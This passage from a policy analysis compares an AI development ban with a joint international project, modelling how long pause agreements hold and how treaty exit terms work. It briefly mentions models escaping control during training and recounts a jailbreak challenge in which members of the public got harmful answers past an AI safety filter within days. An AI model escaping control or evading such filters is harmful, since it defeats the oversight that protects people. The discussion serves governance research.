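A ceiling is more practical inside a joint project than outside it. Inspectors elsewhere can count only raw training compute, whereas the project's own staff know how good their methods are and can estimate "effective compute", which includes the gains from better methods. Hastings-Woodhouse would have staff report to the leadership every quarter, whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. For comparison, in 2025 OpenAI's own framework called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a thousandfold increase,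 those factors would mean about ten, five and four rounds of tests respectively. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the reporting level well below the level at which the project must halt, because abilities sometimes appear without warning and a model could escape or do harm before its training is finished.

The members of a joint project can raise its capability ceiling. Every model that reaches the ceiling without incident will look like evidence that the ceiling is too low, and the members who have received least from the project will be the first to argue for raising it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project need approval from a board of technical experts, and a written case that the next stage is safe, before it trains a new model. A separate team would estimate the risk, and staff who disagreed could stay anonymous and have a representative argue for them. In the American version, Congress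 would give the board its legal power, whereas a joint project's board would get its power from the governments that were waiting for the project's results.

The IAEA, which both promotes and polices nuclear technology, has been under this kind of pressure for decades. Developing countries pushed for more technical aid in the 1970s, and the agency's spending on aid grew from $1.4 million in 1962 to more than $36 million in 1985, after adjusting for inflation. Until 2005 its safeguards department reviewed aid projects only after the fact. One retired official recalled marking several projects as risky and astonishing the colleagues in charge, who had never seen anyone do so and had no plan for responding. Between 1998 and 2006 the US government flagged 1,565 projects as possible proliferation risks, but for 97 per cent of them it had been given little more than a title. Aid could help the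 bomb spread even if nobody at the agency wanted that, because members wanted their projects, staff wanted to provide them, and the checks were weak.

Since 1977, after India's nuclear test, the agency has kept fairly well to a rule against helping anyone enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The rule names particular activities, so a breach would be obvious. A rule against building AI that is "too capable" would be much easier to interpret loosely.

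Slow scaling would probably last longer than a fixed ceiling, because members would have to accept delay rather than refusal. It also has an advantage over today's race, because a project with no lawful rival can take an extra year without losing its lead. In the invented example, training a new generation every four years instead of every year cuts the number of generations in two decades from twenty to five. With a constant risk per generation, the chance of catastrophe falls from 46 to 14 per cent. But if the second premise is true, slow scaling only delays the catastrophe, which would greatly benefit the people who lived in the meantime but would still count as failure. The schedule would be hardest to keep if an undeclared project appeared somewhere else, because members would then have a respectable safety argument for speeding up.

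Restricting the joint project to narrow research is the limit most likely to hold. A model trained only on proteins differs from a general one in both data and size, so in this case, at least, permitted work can be told apart from forbidden work. Members who wanted medicines would get them and might not press for more. Such a project would be quite safe, but it would differ little from the draft ban.

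Safety research has more to offer, but its boundary is harder to draw. Researchers learning to control powerful systems will eventually want one to study, and they will want AI to do some of the work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes fixed limits on the authority of AI systems that do research, with closer supervision the more they speed it up. But a system that can design alignment experiments can probably also design better training methods, and a member impatient for results would only have to ask for a slightly broader definition of safety to include that work. The biological weapons treaty has had the same difficulty with defensive research, although scientists in that field could at least distinguish a vaccine from a weapon.

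The tighter and clearer any of these limits is, therefore, the less the project gives its members that a ban would not. A government that trusts its partners to keep a strict limit for decades should probably trust them to keep a ban. The project makes most sense to someone who thinks that solving alignment will take models somewhat stronger than existing ones.

### Theft and seizure

Even if a joint project stopped in time, its models could be stolen. They would be the best in the world, and the project would also employ the people who knew how to make better ones. Under a ban, thieves could steal only old models, many of which anyone can already download.

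Khan's theft suggests that the danger would extend well beyond the central laboratory, to contractors, translators and suppliers. A stolen AI model could probably be used much sooner than what Khan stole. He took home plans and a list of firms, but Pakistan still had to build the plants and make the centrifuges work. By Kroenig's account, it assembled its first weapon in 1990, fifteen years after the theft and with considerable Chinese help. Somebody who copied a finished AI model would have a working system as soon as they found the chips to run it, and if they were careful, the project might not know the model had been copied.

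A government-backed project could guard its models better than a company can. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Barnett and Scher, who dislike the idea of an American national project, still list limited spread of the technology among its advantages. Models would be harder to guard in a joint project, because it would employ citizens of many states, some with intelligence services interested in the results. Keeping foreign nationals out of the sensitive work would make theft less likely but, like MAGIC's compartments, could make their governments suspicious.

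The host state could keep the laboratory without having to steal anything, and Forethought's shutdown switches might not stop it. When India broke the spirit of its agreement with Canada, Canada could stop helping but could not take the reactor back. Hastings-Woodhouse advises a national project to prepare for a power grab from within and for military threats from abroad. In a joint project, the host government itself might grab power, and the people responsible for stopping it would be subject to that government's laws and police.

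Solving the alignment problem would remove the main danger of the project's work, but it would also give the host a much stronger reason to seize the project. A host that seized a superintelligence nobody could control would gain nothing, although its leaders might not believe that until it was too late. Once the project's scientists had learned to make such a system obey, the host could gain power over every other member by taking it.

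## Two estimates of how long an AI agreement would hold

Treaties on biological and nuclear weapons give failure rates for technologies that changed slowly. Two works published in 2026 estimate how long an agreement about AI would hold. In one, an economist's model of a pause between two rival powers, support for the pause runs out after about a year and a half. In the other, supporters of such a deal reportedly give it only about an even chance of lasting ten years in good condition. Neither work directly compares a ban with a joint project, but both help identify what would weaken an agreement over time.

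### The follower's catch-up time

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. One country is six months behind the other. Either might secretly start developing again, and Gan asks how long the other would have to respond. Several of the model's starting numbers come from the forecasters behind Plan A.

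Suppose the follower cheats while the leader, suspecting nothing, stays paused. The follower gains on the leader in two ways. It does its own research at a speed *a*, and it copies the leader's methods, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. Copying slows down as less remains to copy, so a halted leader stays ahead for longer than six months. If the gap is *G*₀ at the start and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

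*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*)

months. The fraction *δG*₀/*a* compares the initial speed of copying with the speed of the follower's own research. Gan assumes that the follower would need 12 months to catch up, which implies that copying starts out nearly four times as fast as research.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, and that four times as much computing makes research twice as fast, so *a* doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' best AI models stays the same while both obey, so comparing the models would not show that the follower could catch up faster. If the follower began cheating after one year, it would do its own research twice as fast as at the start, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about 8.2 months. If it began after two years, the formula gives 5.1 months. Gan's full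 model, in which research also speeds up while the follower is catching up, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months.

### What inspection must achieve and what it may cost

Gan gives each country a value for each of four outcomes:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.6 |

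Survival is worth 1 and control of the technology is worth 4, and the countries split control equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A pause that both countries keep is therefore worth 90 per cent of 3 (survival plus half the control) minus 0.2, or 2.5, to each.

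Without inspection, each country does better by developing, whatever the other does, so they race and get 1.0 each. Inspectors can change this, because a country that they catch in time gets the race, worth 1.0, instead of the successful breakout, worth 3.2. Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would uncover a secret project, in findings per month, and *w* the response window in months. The project then stays hidden for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

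2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*))

This simplifies to *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Gan calls this number *ξ*, and it measures how tempting a breakout is. In general,

*ξ* = ln[(*B* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]

where *B* is the value of a successful breakout, *C* the value of cooperating and *R* the value of a race. To deter cheating, inspectors need a finding rate of at least *ξ*/*w*, so a window half as long requires twice as much inspection.

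Each country also has to be willing to pay. If a finding rate of one per month costs each country *η*, it will accept a rate of at most (*C* − *R*)/*η*, because beyond that point it would rather race. Gan sets *η* at 27, which makes the limit 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. An agreement needs both conditions to hold, so the response window must be at least

*w* = *ξη*/(*C* − *R*) = 0.383 × 27/1.5 = 6.89 months

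| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, when support for the pause ends. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but paying them would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would expect from a race. In this model, the agreement fails because it becomes too expensive, and this happens before anyone has cheated.

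Deterrence in this sense is rather weak. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, and it holds back only because cheating is worth no more on average than complying. Governments that saw a breakout as a possible catastrophe would want cheating to succeed less often. Reducing the success rate to 10 per cent would take about six times as much inspection, and at Gan's prices neither country would pay for that even in the first month.

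### What moves the date

| Change to the model | Last month in which both countries would support the pause |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never supported |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
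| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supported |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never supported |

If inspection costs half as much, the date depends partly on the length of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months. After month 31.8, a cheater would not have time to catch up before the pause ended, so the calculation no longer applies.

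Gan supposes that matched safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe during a mutual pause from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent. This raises the value of cooperating only from 2.5 to 2.6, but the agreement lasts more than six months longer because cheating is less tempting and each country is willing to pay for more inspection.

An agreement would be harder to maintain between near-equal rivals. In the main example, the follower gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from copying, which helps less as it approaches the leader. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could rely on its own research instead and close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example. If the countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a brief lead does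 little harm.

Greater fear of catastrophe doesn't always make the agreement last longer. It does in a simple comparison of one state's gains and risks. But in Gan's model, the leader must also be willing to restart development if it catches the follower cheating. When Gan simulates a race between the two countries, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent, twice the figure in the main example. At that level the leader would rather keep waiting than race, and the follower knows this, so inspection can't deter it from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. Support for the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. If the danger is much milder, cooperation is worth so little that support ends almost immediately.

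### Chosen values, joint projects and frozen chips

Gan states that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Month 18.9 therefore deserves little weight as a forecast. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it follows from the growth of computing power and appears in every variation that has a window. However, the shrinking matters only if being overtaken does lasting damage. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts and still reaches the final level of capability first, so a follower that cared only about finishing first would gain nothing by cheating.

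Countries in the model can pause or develop AI separately, but they can't develop it together. The model still suggests that a joint project might have two opposite effects, though this is an inference and not one of Gan's results. If the benefits of membership raised the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and changed nothing else, support would last until about month 25, as it does with matched safety research. But pooled development would probably also let the follower catch up with the leader, and agreements between equals end sooner or never start.

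Gan doesn't model a treaty that stops computing power from growing either, but we can infer the result from the equations. With zero growth, a cheating follower would need about 15 months to catch up, whether it started in the first year of the pause or the twentieth. The figure is higher than 12 months because no new chips would arrive while it was catching up. Since 15 months is well over 6.89, support for the pause would never run out for this reason.

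Such a treaty would have to restrain research as well as chips. If better methods count as extra computing power, a threefold improvement every year would end support at about month 25, even if no chips were added. An improvement of 1.5 times a year, roughly what might remain if a ban cut research computing to a tenth, would end it after about six years. These are rough extensions of Gan's equations and assume that the agreed pause is long enough for the limit to matter. They suggest that a strict ban would hold longer than a pause that lets chips pile up. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not get the full benefit, because it keeps the chip factories running.

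Another inference is that catching up in secret would take longer than it does in the model. The model's follower cheats with its whole national programme, whereas a country with inspectors in its data centres could secretly use only the chips they had never found. By the same equations, a hidden project that began at the start of the pause with 1 per cent of the follower's computing power would need about 25 months to catch up, instead of 12. A government could expel the inspectors and use all its chips, but then the leader would know immediately.

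### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends an agreement called Plan A and describes, year by year, how it might go. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, though they do try to predict what would follow if governments adopted it. In their scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal.

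Under Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. As Astral Codex Ten explains, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba continue to train and sell models, but only in data centres that both governments can audit. The governments set a common ceiling on capability and raise it together. Plan A is therefore a form of licensed development, with no central laboratory. The companies must also publish their research, which lets dozens of others catch up. In 2035 development pauses at about the level of the best human experts, and those systems work on alignment until development restarts in 2040.

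Plan S is a shutdown in which all major countries ban AI research and computer scientists come to see it much as biologists see human cloning. The AI Futures Project treats this as a serious alternative, and one of its team wrote in the discussion under the launch announcement that it "might even be better than Plan A". According to the blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the group decided against Plan S because they expect a shutdown to be unstable over time and hard to get governments to accept. They think an agreement has to keep moving forward and give people some of the benefits. Axios' *First look* (2026) similarly reported that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it forever.

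Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he thinks governments would have only a decade or two to use an AI agreement, rather than the few decades they would have if cheaper AI were the only limit. His first reason is that past arms agreements have ended sooner than that limit would require. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lapsed after a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government that signed an AI agreement and then did nothing for fifty years would therefore probably be back where it began. His second reason is that inspectors would miss some chips. The forecasters calculated that a secret project using those chips would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

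Plan A might therefore be safer even if it would last no longer than a shutdown, because it needs less time. It would have expert-level AI working on alignment throughout the pause, whereas a shutdown would leave the problem to human researchers with older tools. This advantage depends on the AI producing sound research. Soares, who supports a ban, thinks people working with such systems would probably converge on wrong answers, in which case finishing by 2040 would gain nothing.

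Yudkowsky and Soares would use a ban to wait for more intelligent researchers. One commenter suggested greatly raising the whole population's intelligence, but an *AI 2040* author replied that this would be very unlikely even 60 years from now.

Gan's model raises difficulties for Plan A. Plan A's pause lasts five years, but in the model's main example support ends at month 18.9. If the pause began in January 2035, that would be in late July 2036, more than three years before the planned restart. Plan A would also let rivals catch up and let computing power keep growing, both of which shorten the window. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's follow-up post, one of the planners explained that they chose growth in chips because secret projects can copy better methods but can't copy chips, so it is safer for lawful progress to come from chips. Whether chips are the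 better choice depends on who is more likely to break the deal. Extra chips in audited data centres are little help to a small hidden project, but they would help a government that openly left the deal and took the data centres with it.

The follow-up post also says that a version of Plan A that limited chips instead of methods might be easier to enforce. It would address the worry that idle computing power becomes "dry tinder" for a race if the deal breaks down. One participant in the launch discussion thought that heavy restrictions on the chip supply alone could, in many cases, delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. That is a guess, but it fits the inference from Gan's equations that slower growth in computing power would make an agreement last longer.

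### The forecast of decline

The group set out its estimates of how a deal might decay in a supplement titled "Deal Decline". In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the critic Friedman reports that the group's own analysis gives Plan A's agreement a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman also reports that individual authors think Plan A has between a 3 and 15 per cent chance of happening at all.

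An impaired agreement might still prevent superintelligence, for example if inspectors had lost access to a few sites but both governments were still complying. The chance that the deal fails at its main purpose within ten years could therefore be lower than 48 per cent. That estimate is still striking because it comes from people who recommend the deal.

If 52 per cent of such agreements survive ten years and the yearly failure rate is constant, that rate is 1 − 0.52^(1/10), or about 6.3 per cent. This is nearly twenty times the highest rate at which a thirty-year halt would be dependable. It happens to be close to the 7 per cent rate at which new countries built their first nuclear bombs after 1970. An agreement that began in 2029 would have a 49 per cent chance of still being in force in 2040. It would have a 27 per cent chance (0.52²) of lasting twenty years and a 4 per cent chance (0.52⁵)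 of lasting fifty.

A ten-year estimate is a poor guide to fifty years unless the yearly failure rate is constant. The rate could fall with time. Suppose half the possible agreements are sturdy, with a yearly failure rate of 1 per cent, and half are fragile, with a rate of 18 per cent, and nobody can tell which kind they are signing. Most of the fragile ones fail within the first decade, so an agreement that survives it is probably sturdy. The rate could also rise from almost nothing, as hidden projects accumulate results and the response window shrinks. All three patterns in the table fit the reported ten-year estimate.

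| How the failure rate behaves | Survives 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 6.3% a year | 52% | 27% | 14% | 4% |
| Half of agreements sturdy, half fragile | 52% | 42% | 37% | 30% |
| Rises steadily from zero | 52% | 7% | 0.3% | Practically none |

Plan A could easily follow a more irregular pattern. It would be fragile at first, while inspectors were still installing their equipment. Friedman notes that the group's own assessment lists core parts of the verification system as not started or behind schedule, although the story allows only about three years from prototypes to worldwide enforcement. The strain might then ease for a few years and return when the pause began, because governments would have to stop just as AI was becoming most valuable. American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 would add further risks.

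The 48 per cent figure is for Plan A, so it doesn't measure how much sooner or later a shutdown would fail. A shutdown offers people fewer benefits and its members would be waiting longer, which could raise its failure rate. But it would also leave fewer chips and weaker models for a government to seize as it left. Whether the rate for Plan S is higher than 6.3 per cent depends on which effects are larger.

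### Whether a shutdown would break first

Several readers thought *AI 2040* underestimated Plan S. In the launch discussion, one argued for dismantling the chip industry, the drastic option that Scher and colleagues had passed over, and dispersing its engineers. If the deal then failed, rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, which governments could use to revive the deal. The reader also expected a long pause to improve the world, reasoning that hardly anyone in 1926 would have predicted today's friendship between France and Germany, and that the United States and China might be on similar terms by 2126.

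One author replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A project with 100,000 hidden chips gains little when everyone else has millions of chips and advanced AI, but after a shutdown it could be the most advanced in the world. The author imagined such a project in 2040. It had made its methods ten or a hundred times as efficient since 2030 and was only a few years from automating AI research, while diplomats were still arguing about how to restart development safely.

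The reader thought countries frightened enough to blow up their own chip factories would be unlikely to start a secret AI project with hidden chips, and put the chance that spies would discover one at more than 70 per cent. The hidden chips might also wear out after about five years, with no factory to replace them. And a secret AI would still need robots and factories before it could win a war, which would be hard to hide in a world with few of either. This last argument is strong for an AI of roughly human ability but weaker for a superintelligence, which might find a way to win with less equipment.

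The exchange suggests that dismantling the chip industry protects much better against open withdrawal than against a hidden project. A government that withdrew openly would start almost from nothing and give the others years of warning. But one that had hidden chips before the shutdown would be better placed than under Plan A, at least until the chips broke.

Fear of AI might not keep members compliant under either plan. Another commenter argued that governments that consider AI very dangerous will agree on a lower ceiling, but each could still gain an advantage by going slightly above it. In this view, fear makes the agreement stricter, but whether it lasts depends on transparency and good faith. That seems right for a government that thinks it can control a system slightly above the ceiling. A government convinced by the hard-alignment view would have no use for the advantage, because the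 system would endanger that government as much as its rival.

Plan A also depends on regulators noticing when companies improve their methods, and the reader who wanted to dismantle the factories imagined how they might fail. In this example, an Indian company publishes a paper on a new set of training data, and its regulator approves. Academics begin to suspect that the model has become smarter in ways that standard tests don't show, and that the paper leaves out too much for others to reproduce the work. American officials have only 200 staff and many unrelated complaints to handle. By the time they raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique. Everyone accepts it because nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement to a chatbot.

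The reader concluded that regulators could slow progress in methods by no more than half, and trusted governments much more to control physical objects such as chips. AI assistants might make the regulators quicker than this, but the story believably shows how licensed development could erode while every company kept its licence. The plan in *AI 2040* relies partly on compulsory publication to discourage companies from investing in new methods, but Romeo Dean, who helped write it, conceded in a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

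In a comment quoted by Zvi, Soares doubted that Plan A would work as written but thought the attempt might produce evidence that persuaded leaders to switch to Plan S. Licensed development would then last only until its members had seen enough to want a ban, and its early end would be a success. But they would start the ban with stronger models and more chips than if they had shut everything down in 2029, which would make the ban harder to keep.

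Friedman objects to Plan A's reliance on inspection. Inspectors can tell whether a country has broken the rules, but they can't give it a reason to keep accepting them as power shifts. Plan A would offer China access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, and would write the rules into domestic law so they could survive a change of leaders.

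Gan's model holds each country's values fixed for the whole pause, so it leaves out the kind of change that worries Friedman. One variation shows how much such a change could matter. If the leader could expect 60 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and support for the pause would end at month 2.9.

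## How each arrangement ends: expiry, withdrawal and collapse

A permitted project could last longer than a ban and still be more dangerous, because its collapse could leave more chips and better methods for the race that followed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years and a project has a 35 per cent chance. If the race that followed had a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe after a ban and a 60 per cent chance after a project, the risk of catastrophe from collapse would be 15 per cent under the ban and 21 per cent under the project. An agreement that ended as its members planned might not lead to a race, but treaties seldom include such a plan.

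### Planned endings

Finke examined the exit terms of several arms and environmental treaties. The drafters set dates or gave members a way to leave, but none defined the point at which the treaty's purpose would be achieved.

| Treaty | Stated duration | Notice a member must give | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922), on the size of fleets | To the end of 1936, then until someone gives notice | Two years, and the treaty then ends for everyone | Japan |
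| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), on missile defences | Unlimited | Six months | The United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987), on the ozone layer | No end date | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
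| START (1991), on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals | 15 years, renewable | Six months | Nobody; it expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010), its later successor | 10 years, extendable by up to five | Three months | Nobody; Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015), on climate | No end date | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
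| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year, or longer if the leaver is at war | Nobody |

Most of these treaties limit something that will stay dangerous, so their drafters had no reason to set a condition for ending the limits. Members of an AI ban might want such a condition, since many would hope to build superintelligence safely some day.

A relaxation condition is a condition written into an agreement that loosens its limits when met. Finke imagines members raising a compute cap in steps as they meet such conditions, until the cap is so high that the agreement has in effect ended. A good condition would be accurate, meaning that it tracks the real danger. Everyone should be able to verify whether it has been met, and it should leave governments enough sovereignty that they are willing to sign. Finke puts accuracy first and sovereignty second, and grades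 the candidates like this:

| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty left to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events, as judged by a member that wants to leave | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
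| Progress in safety research and in society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions that a later body will write | Not graded | Not graded | High |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but governments would struggle to agree on how to measure it. They could appoint a council of experts and ask whether the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years would be substantially lower with the agreement than without it. But a government might reject the council's answer if it worried mainly about unemployment or was more cautious than the council.

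A narrower test would be easier to agree on but could be badly misleading. Finke describes a trial in which Anthropic paid outsiders to try to get harmful answers past a filter. After about 3,000 hours, nobody had found an approach that worked on all ten test questions. When Anthropic opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too soon.

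Incident counts have a different weakness, which is that people can manipulate them. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. If the limits depended on that number, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause a few more incidents. Companies would work hard to meet any condition, whether or not doing so made AI safer.

Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions for lifting the limits until later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If the members still could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This follows the model of the ozone treaties, in which governments promised little more than research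 in 1985 and agreed on binding limits two years later. AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned, so Finke would impose the limits on AI at once.

Finke's plan is weakest when members disagree, because a government that wanted to resume development could refuse every proposed condition and every extension until the agreement ended. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each member of the Executive Council can block any loosening, so a government that wanted to keep the ban would have the advantage. If members could repeat Finke's two-year extension, a thirty-year halt would need 13 extensions. If each had a 95 per cent chance of being agreed, the halt would have a 51 per cent chance of lasting that long. For a 90 per cent chance, each extension would have to be more than 99 per cent certain.

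Finke assumes a cap on compute without a ban on research. A short term suits such a cap, because better methods would force the members to renegotiate it within a few years anyway.

### Leaving early

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the rules for ending or leaving a treaty when the treaty's own terms don't. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

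| Article | When a party may leave |
|---|---|
| 54 | In the way the treaty itself allows, or at any time if all the parties consent |
| 56 | If the treaty has no exit terms, only where the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it |
| 62 | After a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent and the change radically transforms what they still have to do |

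A ban without exit terms would therefore bind its members quite tightly on paper. Finke thinks a member might most plausibly invoke Article 62 if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had. That argument might well fail, because the member would have to show that nobody had foreseen this danger, and the people drafting an AI ban would surely have discussed it. A member that cited the discovery of much cheaper training methods would face the same difficulty.

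Law alone would not stop a determined state from leaving. The United Nations Charter has no provision for withdrawal, yet Indonesia left the UN in January 1965 and returned the following year. But other governments will find it easier to justify sanctions against a state that had no legal right to leave.

Most arms treaties let members withdraw, usually after extraordinary events, as in the Biological Weapons Convention, and each member judges for itself which events qualify. In 2002 the United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union, a state that had ceased to exist a decade earlier. The United States said the treaty stopped it from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

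Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members should be free to resume development in time to stay ahead. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one company has finished a leading AI data centre in about four, so Finke uses four. If the cap were lower, the outsider could use a smaller building and might finish sooner.

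Scher and colleagues chose a twelve-month notice period to give the remaining members time to disarm a state that is leaving. Finke chose four months so that members could respond quickly to a state that never joined. Four months is short for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so roughly seven in ten require at least as much. Finke would not include a right to withdraw if no outsider could build advanced AI.

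One reason Finke gives is the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no country could leave before the end of 1936. But Japan gave notice in the last days of 1934, which ended the treaty on the first permitted date. The restriction may have delayed Japan's withdrawal without making it less likely.

### Whether easy exit is worth having

A right to leave makes an agreement easier to abandon, but it makes governments more willing to sign, because they know they can get out if their view of the danger changes. It may also reduce cheating. Finke expects more violations where an agreement leaves its members too little sovereignty, since a state that can't leave openly may stop complying in secret, without warning.

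The first table shows no sign that short notice periods lead to early departures. The Biological Weapons Convention requires only three months' notice and has never lost a member, while the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice despite a one-year notice period. However, governments consider how tempting it will be to leave when they set exit terms, so the table can't show what would have happened to the same treaty under different terms.

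To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the United States and China have a 30 per cent chance of signing an agreement that has no right to leave, and that this agreement would have a 4 per cent chance of failing each year. Adding a right to leave doubles the chance of signing to 60 per cent but raises the yearly chance of failure to 6 per cent.

| Chance that an agreement exists and is holding | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
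|---|---|---|---|
| No right to leave | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Right to leave | 32% | 17% | 5% |

With these numbers, the right to leave is worth having for the first 33 years. It suits governments that want a decade or two to prepare for advanced AI, but is less suited to supporters of the strongest hard-alignment view, who may need the halt to last much longer.

### A ban that opens into a joint project

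States could begin with a ban and replace it with a joint project once they trusted the safety research. Scher and colleagues allow for this in their proposed ban. Before states lift it, Scher and colleagues might want to see a strong alignment field with years of success, broad agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and good controls on misuse. They would also want a globally monitored project to exist by then, and governments might add demands about unemployment or the concentration of power.

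The evidence would be hard to get, because a ban would deny researchers the stronger systems they need for their tests. Finke's idea of raising the cap in steps could help, because researchers could test their methods on slightly more capable systems before the next increase. On the hard-alignment view, though, the same steps could gradually turn a cautious ban into the dangerous project it was meant to prevent.

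A believable promise of a later project should help keep members in a ban. They would see the benefits of AI as delayed rather than lost, and a state that left early would risk its place in the project. But Finke doubts that governments would ever create a global project. It would take perhaps unprecedented coordination, and the project could become powerful relative to any single member, which few governments would want. If the ban could end only after a particular state joined the project, that state would also have considerable power to prolong the ban by staying out. Members that concluded the project was never coming would have the same reasons to leave as under a permanent ban.

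If the promise convinced companies that a ban would end on a known date, they could also spend its last years legally stockpiling chips and planning training runs. Finke warns that members might have to tighten the limits to make up for this. They might also face a wave of lobbying as the date approached. But a known date may discourage secret projects near the end. In Gan's model, a country then has too little time left to gain much by cheating.

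Ending the ban when researchers pass a safety test would make stockpiling a worse investment, because nobody would know how long the chips would sit idle. Companies would try to influence the test instead. Members could reduce both problems by loosening the limits gradually, so that being ready on the first day gave little advantage. They could also do so by giving larger shares in the later project to states that had complied well with the ban.

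Licensed development can also turn into something close to a ban. In 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that Plan A's pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment. By then, the plan's members would own far more chips than they had at the start.

### Dry tinder

Those chips are the main reason to worry about how a permitted programme might collapse. Plan A is designed to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better systems that speed it up further. It would slow improvements in AI methods from about 2030 but let companies keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at a city's gates and then filling the streets with wooden buildings. If the deal failed, the added chips would make the intelligence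 explosion much faster than it would have been without the deal.

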